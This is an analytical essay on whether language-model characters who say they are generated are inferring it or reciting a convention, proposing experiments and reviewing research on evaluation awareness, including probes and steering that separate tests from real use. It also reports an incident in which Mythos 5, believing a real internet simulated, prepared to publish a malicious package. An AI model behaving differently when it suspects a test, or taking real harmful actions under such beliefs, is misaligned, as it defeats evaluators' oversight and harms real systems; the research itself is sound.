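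The main uncertainty is whether the errors favour characters who understand their situation, as the argument requires. The errors that researchers have measured mostly favour lighthouses, stock names and repeated sentences. Samin's main example is janus getting Harry Potter and Voldemort to realise that a language machine was generating their world. If janus used Loom for this, as for the Harry Potter story that Alexander quotes, janus's own choices could have produced that result. Samin also suggests that a model may favour characters who notice oddities because characters who break the fourth wall do so in its training text. If so, a character who merely recites the discovery script would gain as much influence as one who had worked out where she was.

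## Tests that vary the evidence and hold the genre fixed

To test whether a character that says it is generated is repeating a learned convention or making an inference, an experimenter can remove the signs of machine writing from a story, restore them, and then repeat both steps with a story of another genre.

### Four versions of one story

The experimenter starts with a story opening of about a thousand words that a person wrote and never published, so no model can have read it. In it, a woman travels to Bath to settle her dead brother's debts and stops at an inn. The experimenter prepares four versions, two realist and two metafictional. The same things happen in all of them, but the realist narrator simply reports the events, while the metafictional narrator keeps joking about how novels treat dead brothers. One version of each kind is clean, and the other contains signatures, which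 are features more common in machine-sampled text than in human writing. For example, the innkeeper's greeting might recur word for word twice.

A base model continues each version a few hundred times at temperature 1, and the experimenter counts the continuations in which a character claims to be generated. The table gives invented results for a pure reciter, which responds only to genre; a pure tracker, which responds only to the signatures; and a mixture of the two.

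| Version of the story | Pure reciter | Pure tracker | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realist, clean | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Realist, with signatures | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| Metafictional, clean | 20% | 1% | 20% |
| Metafictional, with signatures | 20% | 5% | 24% |

The relevant comparison is between the clean and marked versions of the same genre. Signatures don't change the reciter's rate, which depends entirely on the narrator's jokes. They raise the tracker's rate by four points in either genre. The mixture's rate is affected by both the jokes and the signatures.

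Real mixtures may not give such clear results. In the earlier calculation about the Victorian phone, evidence of a machine barely changed the total because it also made metafiction less likely. A metafictional story could therefore give a flat result even when the predictor was responding strongly to the evidence. A realist story is a better test because it has few conventional claims to lose. It also helps to count separately the claims that name a machine.

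But a reciter's rate could also rise in the realist story, if it treats the repeated greeting as a cue for a ghost story. A rise therefore shows only that the signatures had some effect, and further controls are needed to identify it. A flat rate in the realist story counts against tracking, at least for the signatures used.

### How many continuations it takes

To compare two rates, p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number of continuations of each version is

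n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance (80 percent *power*) of detecting a difference of this size if it exists. For rates of 1 and 5 percent, the answer is about 280 continuations per version, or 1,120 for all four. The experimenter would then expect about three claims from the clean realist story and fourteen from the marked one. With counts this small, an exact test is safer than the approximation, but it requires about 330 continuations per version.

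Other cases require many more continuations. Detecting the mixture's rise from 20 to 24 percent in the metafictional story takes about 1,680 continuations per version, because a rate near 20 percent varies much more by chance. If signatures raise the rate of claims from 0.1 to 0.5 percent, the test requires about 2,900 per version. Rates that low are realistic, since in Šekrst's tests the Pythia model wrote a speaker who called itself an AI in about 0.15 percent of its continuations.

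One story is also too few. Continuing it 280 times gives a precise result for that story but doesn't show whether other stories would behave the same way. Using 20 stories with 14 continuations each is better, but continuations of the same story tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.1, the 280 continuations carry only as much information as about 120 independent ones. Using every story in both its clean and marked versions recovers some of the lost information, since each story serves as its own comparison.

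With access to a model's probabilities, a researcher can measure how likely a particular line, such as "some machine is writing this", is after each version, without sampling. Šekrst also used this method, which removes the noise of random draws, but she warns that a model can give a high probability to a sentence it would never produce. Measuring one fixed line also misses every other wording of the claim.

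### Preparing the texts and reading the answers

Planting signatures of machine generation by hand keeps the plot and length constant, but it tests only the signatures the experimenter thought of. Alternatively, a model can write the marked version from an outline of the clean one. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) gives some reason to think this would preserve the genre. In its comparison, generated science fiction and mysteries were closer to human fiction of the same genre than to any other genre, but still distinguishable from it, partly by their narrative register. The difference in register is a drawback, because if the machine-written version is also more solemn, a heroine might brood about her existence because of the solemn prose rather than because of the signatures. Running the experiment both ways would expose this.

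The clean versions also accumulate sampled text once the model begins to continue the human opening, and after ten pages most of what precedes a character's remark is machine-written. Counting only claims in the first few hundred words limits the problem. Sampling at a temperature of 1 also limits it, because at that temperature an ideal predictor's own text gives it, on average, no evidence that the text was generated.

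The tests also need a rule for deciding when a character has claimed to be generated. A search for "AI" or "machine" would mostly find passages about AIs, not speakers who say they are one. In the base models Šekrst tested, continuations that mentioned an AI in the third person outnumbered those in which a speaker called itself one by about 125 to 1 for Pythia and 15 to 1 for OLMo. She also found that changing the order in which her sorting program checked its categories altered a fifth of the labels. She fixed her forty test items after a pilot and left them unchanged during the main runs, a precaution worth copying for both the prompts and the scoring rules.

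*Trilemma* (2026), a study of AI agents that have to choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, scores such remarks more finely. Its scheme separates an agent that notices something artificial about how its environment runs, such as a clock that moves only when it uses a tool, from an agent that thinks the situation or the people in it were made up for its benefit. A remark that blames one odd timestamp on whoever built the scenario gets its own label. A similar scheme for fiction could separate "that clock is wrong", "somebody built this town" and "something is choosing my words", of which only the last is about text. *Trilemma* also gives each agent one overall label, because its judges disagreed about how many times to list a recurring thought. For the same reason, a study of fiction should count stories rather than remarks, since a character may repeat the same suspicion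 many times.

### Controls, and the mistake each one catches

*Evidence of another medium.* A character may be reacting to the mere fact that something is wrong with the page. To test this, the experimenter replaces the repeated greeting with stray stage directions ("She crosses to the window. Lights fade.") or a copy editor's note asking the author to check a date. These intrude as much as the greeting did, but they point to a playwright or a publisher, so a heroine who follows the evidence should now suspect that she is in a play or a book. If she still says that a machine is writing her, strangeness alone triggers the remark, and her response to the greeting was not an inference about machines either. The test is better at exposing a learned response than at confirming an inference, because the predictor has already learned from Pirandello that characters near a rehearsal may know they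 are in a play.

*Details that the script does not supply.* Alexander reported that janus's characters could "make pretty good guesses about the nature of GPT-3 itself". But a predictor may have read a good general description of a language model, or taken one from the prompt or an earlier page. A reader of Astral Codex Ten made this objection to the Harry Potter story, in which Harry explains how variants of a text come into being. The reader pointed out that Harry is repeating what Professor Quirrell has just told him and never applies it to himself.

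To catch this mistake, a test has to ask the character for something that neither the training text nor the prompt states. An experimenter could give the model a ten-paragraph story in which a person wrote the opening paragraphs and a model wrote the rest, and have another character ask the heroine where the voice telling their story changed. With nine possible places, random guessing would be right about five or six times in fifty such stories, and the chance of twelve or more correct answers would be under 1%. Because the place varies from story to story, she could not have learned the answer from a film or blog post.

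*Predicting her own text.* Two of the same blog's readers suggested asking a model about its own behaviour. One wanted GPT-3 to complete a sentence beginning "What GPT-3 says when given the prompt" with what it really does say to that prompt. The other would ask which prompts make it answer "Cookies", and how to change them so that it answers "chocolate cookies". A character can be tested in the same way. After the heroine has announced that a machine is drawing her words by chance, a friend asks her what the stranger at the door will be carrying. The experimenter then generates the stranger's entrance a hundred times to check her answer.

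Asking the character to name the likeliest object is too easy, because the predictor that writes her guess also writes the stranger and will tend to produce a lantern in both places. Asking how often the stranger will have a lantern is harder. If he has one in 62 runs out of 100, she could not reach "about six times in ten" by naming whatever came to mind. The control catches a character who makes the claim and then ignores it. Failing it is weaker evidence, since a character could know that she is generated without knowing how likely each outcome is.

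*Human-written speech.* Unlike the claim to be generated, a claim about who wrote particular words can be wrong. The experimenter types some of the paragraphs, samples others of the same length and subject, and has someone in the story ask the heroine whether a machine wrote the last one. If she says yes to 80 percent of the sampled paragraphs, she seems perceptive until it turns out that she also says yes to 80 percent of the typed ones. Psychologists measure the ability to tell two such cases apart by

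d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Equal rates give a d′ of 0. With 80 percent hits and 30 percent false alarms, d′ is about 1.4, which would be real discrimination. The same approach works on a prefilled claim. If the heroine defends it as firmly as one that the model sampled, her defence owes nothing to who wrote the words.

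One test changes only the frame. It tells the Bath story, with the same repeated greeting, as a diary, a letter and a statement to a magistrate. None of these frames has any bearing on whether a machine is writing, so if the greeting leads the heroine to say she is generated, she should say so about equally often in all three. If she says so only in the diary, it is probably because diarists wonder about such things, rather than because of the greeting. The frames must not add evidence of their own. Heading the story "Sample output", for example, would reveal to the heroine that a machine is writing.

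### Which of these tests anyone has run

No published study appears to have run the four-version experiment on characters in stories, or to have planted stage directions to see whom a character would blame. The existing evidence consists of anecdotes from janus and Chakrabarti, without counts, and experiments on models speaking as themselves.

Šekrst's comparison of frames comes closest to fiction, although her story frame identifies the speaker as a chatbot and so can test only recital. Her results do show that the frame begins to matter early in training. In the untrained OLMo network, the share of answers that denied an inner life differed by only 0.4 percentage points across the five frames. After a billion tokens the gap was more than 30 points, and it stayed between 32 and 50 for the rest of pretraining. She treats only some of these comparisons as strict. A request for a story and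 a direct question are different kinds of act, so a speaker may reasonably answer them differently. Two direct questions that differ only in the preceding sentence make a fairer test.

The nearest counterpart to self-prediction is the Situational Awareness Dataset, a set of mostly multiple-choice questions that test whether a language model knows what it is and can reason about its situation. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SAD* page lists seven categories, including introspection, self-recognition and "anti-imitation". The collection has 191,727 items and results from 24 models, covering about a tenth of the possible model-item pairs. All the questions are put to the model itself rather than to a character in a story.

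Asvin G. and Lindsey's prefill experiments on Llama's assistant are one precedent for testing judgements about who wrote a text. Another is the Generalized Turing Test, which Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) describe in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*. A judge model talks to a partner that is, with equal probability, another copy of the judge or a different model told to imitate it. The imitator passes if the judge does hardly better than chance at telling them apart. They ran the test with nine models and found that the judges relied partly on style and partly on hard questions about science and logic. When they repeated it and forbade the judges to rely on identity or surface style, the relations between the models stayed broadly stable.

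In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 is the judge and Gemini 3.1 Pro is imitating Claude. The judge asks whether its partner is exaggerating its Claude-like manner. Gemini admits that one of its earlier answers faked depth, which it had claimed to avoid. The judge admires the admission, remarks that everything fits suspiciously well, and decides that it is talking to Claude. Gemini's apt remarks about its own nature persuaded a judge that was watching for imitation. Someone reading a character's eloquent speech about being machine-generated isn't even watching for it, so the controls need trials in which the character can be wrong.

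### What a striking transcript leaves out

When people see a character say that it is generated, they are usually reading a transcript that somebody chose to share. If such a line appears in one of every 1,000 continuations, for whatever reason, a search of 2,000 branches has about an 86 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰). At Pythia's rate of 0.15 percent, the chance is about 95 percent. A transcript is therefore weak evidence unless the reader knows how many continuations someone searched to find it.

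Janus often published a count of the bits of selection along the path to the finished text. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten wanted discarded branches to count as well. Somebody might find a good passage after 4 bits of selection, look through hundreds of alternatives for something better, and then publish the original as a 4-bit result. The commenter compared this to a well-known comic in which scientists test twenty colours of jelly bean and announce that green seems to cause illness. The other nineteen tests would still matter even if the scientists had tested green first. Another reader replied that janus's figure does count each choice made in the process.

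The two figures measure different things. Bits along the path indicate roughly how much steering the model needed to produce this text, and 4 bits would be a fair description of that even if the user had kept searching. They don't indicate how often the model writes such texts. Anyone concluding that its characters tend to realize their world is generated needs to know that frequency, and estimating it requires counting every branch, including the ones that led nowhere.

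Steering also changes the starting point for later branches. If a user keeps a continuation in which a door opens on nothing, and then one in which a guest mentions a dream, the next hundred continuations all start from a story that has already begun the discovery script. A claim that appears in ten of them has a rate of 10 percent after that opening, but its rate after the original prompt may be a thousand times lower. A useful report would include the prompt, the number of continuations sampled at each branching point, the rule for choosing between them, and every claim that appeared. The number sampled matters for null results too, because if no character makes a claim in 1,000 continuations, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent.

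### Chatbots that a model knows only by description

An experiment can also exclude convention by testing a hypothesis that has no associated convention. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) did this with invented chatbots. Abduction is inference to the best explanation, such as concluding from a wet lawn that it has rained or, if the day was dry and there is a sprinkler nearby, that someone has used the sprinkler. It is "out of context" when the facts that support the explanation come from a model's training rather than its prompt.

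The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three chatbots. Pangolin answers in German whatever the language of the question. Albatross says only "yes" or "no", and always picks the wrong one. Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. For each chatbot, the researchers wrote five questions and answers describing its habits and expanded them to 300. They checked by hand that these texts contained no examples of the behaviour itself, such as a reply from Pangolin in German.

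Next they gave each model a conversation in which its own turns held up to ten answers in the style of one chatbot, then asked for its name and a description of how it behaves. No earlier text had linked the name Pangolin to actual German answers, so the model had no such dialogue to imitate. They ran 100 conversations for each number of examples. Without any examples, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49 percent of the time. With one or more German answers, it did so at least 84 percent of the time and called itself Axolotl, the runner-up, less than 1 percent of the time. Control models that had not read the descriptions never identified themselves in this way.

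The other results were negative. GPT-4o did not identify itself as Albatross, and it called itself Axolotl less often after answers full of vowels than before. GPT-4o mini produced no supporting evidence with any of the three names. Imran and colleagues suggest that Albatross and Axolotl may be harder to produce because they take more tokens than Pangolin, but note that this would not explain why GPT-4o was also best at describing Pangolin's behaviour.

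A second experiment trained GPT-4o in seven rounds on answers with more and more vowel-initial words. The version that had read descriptions of Axolotl averaged 50 percent such words after four rounds, while the version that hadn't read them took all seven. The first version also called itself Axolotl more often for the first two rounds, but by the sixth it used the name less often than at the start, perhaps because later training had overwritten the descriptions.

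Ruling out imitation still leaves two explanations, and Imran and colleagues describe both. GPT-4o may have inferred from the German answers that the speaker always answers in German, and then recalled which chatbot does that. Or training may have given "Pangolin" and the idea of replying in German such similar representations inside the network that German text calls up the name. The researchers propose questions that would distinguish the two, such as which chatbot would *not* have given these answers, or whether the speaker has the name of an amphibian. An association between German and "Pangolin" alone would not be enough to answer these, but the researchers did not put the questions to the model.

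Another model had written the German answers on instruction, and the researchers put them in GPT-4o's turns. GPT-4o therefore drew a conclusion about itself from text that only appeared to be its own. A character in a story would do the same if somebody else had typed her earlier lines.

The design would carry over to fiction without much change. An experimenter could fine-tune a model on articles saying that an invented writing program called Heron mentions the weather in every third paragraph, and include no sample of Heron's prose. A second copy of the model would learn that a human novelist, Mabel Thorne, has the same habit. Both copies would then continue the same story, in which the weather comes up in every third paragraph. No existing film or novel features Heron, so a heroine who says that Heron is writing her cannot be following one. If heroines written by the first copy name Heron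 as their author and those written by the second name Thorne, then what the model believes about the source of such text affects the claim. The experiment would share the original's weakness, since an association between weather and a name could produce the same result. Asking the heroine what Heron would *not* have written would help here too.

### Models that have never read about computers

Researchers can also remove the convention from the training text. Several groups have trained models from scratch on writing from before a chosen date. The largest of these models, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) also describes a "modern twin" with the same architecture, trained on web pages. TypewriterLM, described in *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues,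 2026), has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens from between 1700 and 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) takes a similar approach with Polish from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) with classical Chinese.

Telling a current model to pretend that it is 1900 does not reliably remove its later knowledge, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), so it is no substitute for using a model trained only on text from before that date. *Lüshi-1840* makes a similar point about MonadGPT, which has no real cutoff because it is a modern model further trained on old text.

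A heroine in a story by TypewriterLM could still say that she is invented. Books from its period include *Tristram Shandy* and Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* (1871), in which Tweedledee tells Alice that she exists only in the Red King's dream. A character who says "someone is dreaming us" would therefore be following an ordinary convention. The idea of a machine that writes is in those books too. In *Gulliver's Travels* (1726), a professor at Lagado has built a frame full of words on wooden blocks. In a process much like random sampling from a very bad predictor, his pupils turn the handles, look for runs of words that might form part of a sentence, and dictate them to scribes. The professor expects to produce whole books this way.

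But nobody in Swift's story concludes that the Lagado machine is writing him. If a heroine in a TypewriterLM story heard the innkeeper's greeting for the third time and said that a machine like that must be writing her, she would be connecting the evidence and the idea of the machine to herself, and few writers before 1913 can have made that connection. If this happened more often after repeated greetings than in stories without the repetition, it would be much stronger evidence of inference than the same result in a model trained on today's web.

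Her silence would mean much less. The model has read no machine-sampled text, so it would have to work out from general principles what an engine like Swift's gets wrong. It has also read a lot of text with a different kind of machine error, because most old books reach these models through scanners and text-recognition software. Levine and colleagues show a page of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* with stray symbols in the middle of words and part of a sentence missing. A model that has read thousands of such pages will treat garbled text as normal for a printed book.

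These models are also weak. In Luo and colleagues' comparison on HellaSwag, a test that asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, talkie scored 49.8 percent and TypewriterLM 36.1 percent. GPT-2 XL, from 2019, scored 48.8 percent, and a modern model with 4 billion parameters scored 65.9 percent. Talkie's developers said in April 2026 that they were training a model at the level of GPT-3, the model behind janus's anecdote.

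If a claim does mention computers, a leak of later text into the training data would be the first suspicion. Levine and colleagues report that talkie knows something about the United Nations and the division of Germany because their filter missed some later documents. A model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 reproduced the words "Digitized by Google". The chat versions carry a further risk. Talkie may have picked up a modern chatbot's habits, because its conversational training used Claude as a judge and as a partner, and an earlier version wrote in bullet-point lists after that training. Luo and colleagues were stricter, limiting each of TypewriterLM's training answers to words from the old document it was based on, plus a short list of function words. The base versions are safer for stories because they have not had conversational training.

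Talkie's chat version has described itself as human. *ArisC's Shortform* reports that it says it is a man and claims to remember his childhood. *Talkie, can you describe yourself in human terms?* (2026) quotes another user who received a short autobiography of an unmarried writer, born in Virginia in 1856 and educated at Princeton, though that question asked for a human answer. Convention would still predict these replies, since nearly everyone who says "I" in a book from before 1931 is a person. The replies have no bearing on inference, because the questions contained no evidence that a machine was answering.

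Talkie and its modern twin differ in everything written since 1930, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of discovery stories. A more informative test would train four models of the same size on web text, keeping or removing fiction in which people discover that their world is artificial, and keeping or removing nonfiction about language models. If the model trained with the nonfiction but without the fiction wrote heroines who blamed a machine for the repeated greeting, it could not have learned the discovery script from those stories. Characters written by the model trained with only the fiction would probably blame programmers or aliens, as Galouye's would.

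The closest test so far is Roland and So's comparison of BERT trained with and without novels, but it removed all fiction at once, and BERT was not designed to write stories. *Wieszcz-XIX* describes two series of models with yearly training cutoffs, which economists and others built so that forecasting models would not be trained on text from after the forecast date. One of them, ChronoGPT, runs from 1999 to 2024. Asking each year's model to continue the same marked story would show, without any new training, whether characters began to name language models only after articles about ChatGPT became common online.

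## What research on test recognition shows about cue and inference

No one has measured whether a character's claim to be generated depends on signs of machine writing, but researchers have measured a similar claim many times. Developers test models in invented situations, and models sometimes remark that a situation looks invented. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that its input is a test and not real use. Here too, researchers disagree about whether the model infers this or reacts to surface features that tests happen to share.

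The model's claim is about who wrote its input and why, whereas the Victorian lady's is about where her own words come from. The model can be wrong, since the input may really come from a customer, and researchers can count its mistakes.

### A pizza fact among the essays

In early 2024, Anthropic tested Claude 3 Opus by hiding one stray sentence in hundreds of pages of Paul Graham's writing. According to the sentence, the International Pizza Connoisseurs Association had chosen figs, prosciutto and goat cheese as the most delicious pizza topping. Claude correctly answered a question about the topping, then added, unprompted, that somebody might have put the sentence there as a joke or "to test if I was paying attention".

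Nadeau recalls the dispute that followed in *AI pulls back the curtain*. An Anthropic employee suggested the remark showed a kind of "meta-awareness", but many experts replied that Claude was imitating remarks people had made in its training text. Lucas Beyer, then at Google DeepMind, saw nothing alarming in the remark, and Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face called Anthropic's framing irresponsible.

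Claude was right to suspect a test, but a person who finds an absurd sentence in a serious document might say the same thing, so a model could have learned the remark as a stock response to absurdity. It would have been useful to also hide the sentence in a magazine article about pizza, where it would be silly but not out of place. If Claude had suspected a test there too, the absurdity alone probably triggered the remark.

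### Whether learned suspicion is inference

Nadeau accepts that models learned to be suspicious from human writing, but he argues that they apply a general scepticism to new cases rather than only repeating what they read. Models now make such remarks about situations that researchers have just invented, so they can't be copying them from the training text. When OpenAI's o3 was asked to make a password-hashing function run impossibly fast, it concluded that the request was a trick. Some models also draw on what they know about themselves. When a user asked QwQ-32B to help intimidate a Black family, it speculated that the user might be testing whether it would comply.

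The argument rules out recitation, since a model can't recite a response to a scene that nobody has written before. But a model could also learn a crude rule, such as mentioning a trick whenever a request is absurd, and that rule would work on new requests too. Responses to new scenes therefore show that the model responds to something in the input, but not that it treats this as evidence of a test. The same limit applies to the phone in the Victorian story.

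Nadeau acknowledges that a person would probably have judged all his examples fake. He knows of no unprompted remark about a scenario that wasn't obviously fake, though he suspects that some exist. He also doubts that companies train models to make these remarks, because the remarks would not make a better assistant and the companies seem surprised by them. This is a reasonable guess, but companies mostly keep their training private.

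The rate of false alarms is also uncertain. Sahar Abdelnabi and Ahmed Salem counted unprompted remarks about being tested in the reasoning of Qwen models and found slightly more of them after more blatantly fake requests. But even the requests they labelled "real" were invented, so the count is little help in estimating how often models suspect real users.

According to Nadeau, models are right about 75 percent of the time when researchers ask them outright whether an exchange was a test. How often a model is right when it calls a conversation a test also depends on how common tests are. If one conversation in a hundred is a test and the model is right about 75 percent of both kinds, only about 3 percent of the conversations it calls tests are tests. A fictional character's claim to be generated doesn't have this problem because it is never false.

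### A probe that recognised the layout

Asking a model whether it is being tested also hints that it might be. To avoid this, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, measured the internal states of Llama 3.3 70B. They recorded these states as the model answered yes or no to questions such as whether it knew it was undergoing an evaluation, and used the average difference between the yes and no states as a probe.

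The probe's score is its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test prompt as more test-like than a randomly chosen prompt from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The probe scored 0.816 on prompts it had not been built from, compared with 0.584 for a rule that used only the prompt's length. But some real users' maths questions, which resembled problems from a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), also produced test-like readings.

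Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated a prompt's purpose from its layout, much as the four versions of the Bath story would separate signatures from genre. The experiment gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct four sets of prompts. The first two were ordinary benchmark questions and ordinary user requests. The third was user requests that another model had rewritten as benchmark questions, for example with four answer options. The fourth, standing in for tests that look casual, was the opening lines of dialogues from a reasoning benchmark.

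Devbunova trained a standard probe on only the benchmark questions and ordinary requests, and a paired probe on all four sets so that layout no longer predicted purpose. The table gives the share of prompts each probe classified as tests.

| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines of benchmark dialogues | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
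| Real requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned to recognise the layout. A formal, academic tone without the layout had almost no effect on it. Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the underlying difference between tests and real use, but this is less certain. The first lines of dialogues contain little to show that they come from a test, yet the paired probe classified all of them as tests. The probe may instead have learned what each collection of prompts looks like, since the prompts for the final check came from the same four collections. The study also covers only one small model and one simple kind of probe.

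A model can rely on layout and still reason well, because four lettered options are much more common in tests than in real requests and so are good evidence of a test. It reasons badly if it ignores a better explanation, such as a student pasting in her homework. To find out whether a model is inferring or only reacting to the layout, a researcher could add that explanation to the prompt and see whether the model judges a test less likely.

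Another problem is that a probe depends on the wording of the examples used to build it. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six ways to announce a test and six ways to suggest ordinary use, and put each of the 36 combinations around identical tasks. With the same test announcement, one wording for ordinary use gave a correlation of +0.94 between the probe's score and model size across four Qwen2.5 models, while another gave −0.82. Two earlier studies had disagreed about whether this score rises or falls with size, and Noël's design reproduced both results. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8 percent of the variation in the scores.

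Probes built from different wordings also pointed in directions about 68 degrees apart, compared with about 90 degrees for unrelated directions. A score from one probe with one wording is therefore poor evidence about a particular model, though these results don't show that models fail to represent being tested.

### Several abilities under one name

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the broadest of that year's studies, compared different measures on the same 37 open models, which had up to 32 billion parameters. The models first judged whether each of 500 chat conversations came from a test or from real use. Twenty-four did better than chance. The best, Qwen3 14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Post-training mattered more than size. It raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a family of models,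 while a tenfold increase in parameters raised it by about 0.07.

When Nayan and colleagues used Devbunova's four sets of prompts, the models lost most of their ability to recognize tests. The score of post-trained Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, and that of post-trained Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.644 to 0.491. Both models classified nearly everything in benchmark format as a test. The highest score was 0.622, from a one-billion-parameter model that was right about only 42 percent of the prompts. These results make it doubtful that the prompts contain much evidence of their purpose beyond layout.

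Another experiment seems at first to show that a model's internal representation separates tests from real use better than its answers do. Nayan and colleagues added text to 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half from tests and half from real use. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 57.5 percent to as low as 33.8 percent. A probe trained on the original prompts still separated them almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.98. The researchers conclude that the added text changed the model's answers but left its internal representation intact.

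Both findings have a simpler explanation. One of the additions stated that the assistant was "an AI undergoing testing via a simulated conversation". With this addition, Gemma labeled many more prompts as tests, and its accuracy rose by 27.5 points on the test prompts and fell by 57 on the real ones. Gemma may simply have treated the statement as true. The statement need not have affected the probe, because the prompts themselves had not changed. The test prompts in this dataset are mostly multiple-choice questions about the model's own situation, while the others are real user requests, and Noël found that surface form alone largely separates the two groups.

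Steering gives better evidence that the representation affects what the model says. Pushing the states of Llama 3.1 8B along the direction for tests at three layers at once lowered its AUROC on the chat conversations by up to 0.123, while a random push changed it by 0.009. In three other models, pushing at a single layer changed the score by at most 0.017. A similar experiment on the Victorian lady could therefore show no effect just because it pushed at only one layer.

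Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of evaluation awareness across the models. Only one of the fifteen pairs correlated significantly. Models that were better at spotting tests were less swayed by how researchers framed harmful requests. A model's score on chat conversations predicted neither its score on Devbunova's prompts nor how well a probe worked on it. The researchers conclude that evaluation awareness is at least three loosely connected abilities. They may be right, but unreliable measures also correlate weakly, even when they measure the same thing. Given Noël's results, at least the probe scores look unreliable.

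### From the layout of a question to its purpose

Larger models may use different evidence than smaller ones. Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six models with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters to decide whether a prompt came from a test and explain why, in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*. Another model sorted the explanations into categories and agreed with human judges 93 percent of the time. The table lists the models roughly by size and leaves out explanations that fit none of these categories.

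| Model | Layout or artificial details | A benchmark it remembered | The purpose of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 96.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 90.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.5% | 5.5% | 10.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 15.0% | 17.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 60.0% | 17.5% | 19.5% |

Singh and Chaudhary also estimated how much each token of a prompt contributed to the verdict. The most influential 5 percent of tokens accounted for about 70 percent of the total influence in Phi-3 Mini and about 45 percent in Phi-3 Medium, which suggests that Medium drew on more of the prompt.

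The trend is plausible, but these categories don't correspond exactly to cue and inference. The study's artificial details include a city called Exampleville, and a reader who concludes from that name that the text is made up has drawn a good inference from a surface detail. Recognising a remembered benchmark, however, involves no reasoning about purpose. Singh and Chaudhary also acknowledge that the explanations may have had little to do with the verdicts. Larger models may talk about purpose more partly because they give more sophisticated reasons.

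They then had a model rewrite 200 prompts that the six models had recognised as tests, so that the prompts read like workplace messages or system logs. On average, this changed 48 percent of the verdicts from test to real use. This result doesn't show which kind of evidence the models had used, because rewriting a bare exercise as a colleague's request changes the apparent context as well as the layout, and a careful human reader might change her mind too.

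### When the test was real

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described three Claude models that reached real computer systems during hacking exercises and, for at least part of the time, treated them as part of a simulation. Testers usually worry about the opposite mistake. A follow-up, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), added a fourth incident, from January. In all four, the prompt had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

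Mythos 5 wrongly inferred that the internet it was using was simulated. While preparing to publish a malicious software package, it noted that this would be a real attack if the internet were real. It concluded that it wasn't, because it didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the security certificates and the computers' clocks showed 2026. Both the certificates and the date were genuine. The date probably looked staged because a model's training text ends before its release. When automated scanners began to install the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

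Much like Galouye's Hall, Mythos 5 reasoned from an anomaly to the conclusion that its world was artificial, but Mythos 5 was wrong. It used evidence, and its belief might well have changed if the clocks had shown an earlier year. Its mistake came from a wrong idea of what a real computer looks like. An inference can therefore be bad even when it responds to evidence and is argued explicitly. In this case, the mistake was visible only because the conclusion could be checked against the world.

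The other two models in Anthropic's July report drew different conclusions. An internal research model concluded that its target was real after finding that the machine it had entered belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise. Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real in all four of its runs, but in two it concluded that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison.

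These models' original belief that they were in a simulation came from the prompt, not from inference. Anthropic adds that a realistic target is weak evidence against a simulation, because designers of such exercises include realistic details on purpose. Gemma made a similar mistake when it was given a sentence describing real requests as tests.

### From tests to characters

Devbunova's design can be applied to fiction almost directly. A probe trained on ordinary human and machine stories might learn to recognise lighthouses and heroines called Elara. To prevent this, the training examples would also need human stories about Elara in a lighthouse and machine stories without such features. Noël's results suggest using several sets of examples, since a probe built from one set may reflect the choice of stories.

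Findings on post-training give less support to janus's anecdote as evidence of real inference. The phone scene came from GPT-3, a base model, and base models are generally worse than their post-trained versions at spotting tests. In Asvin G. and Lindsey's experiments, base models also showed little sign of picking out their own text. The lady in the scene would need this kind of recognition to infer that she was generated.

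But success at recognising tests would not show that a model can recognise its own sampling. Somebody else writes the test before the model responds, and the signs are already in the text the model reads. A character's evidence is in text that the same predictor is producing, and under ideal sampling that text gives the predictor no information, on average, about its source. An assistant also knows from its training that it is an AI and that companies test AIs. A Victorian lady in a story would have to infer from an innkeeper's repeated greeting that a machine was generating her world, without having a word for such a machine.

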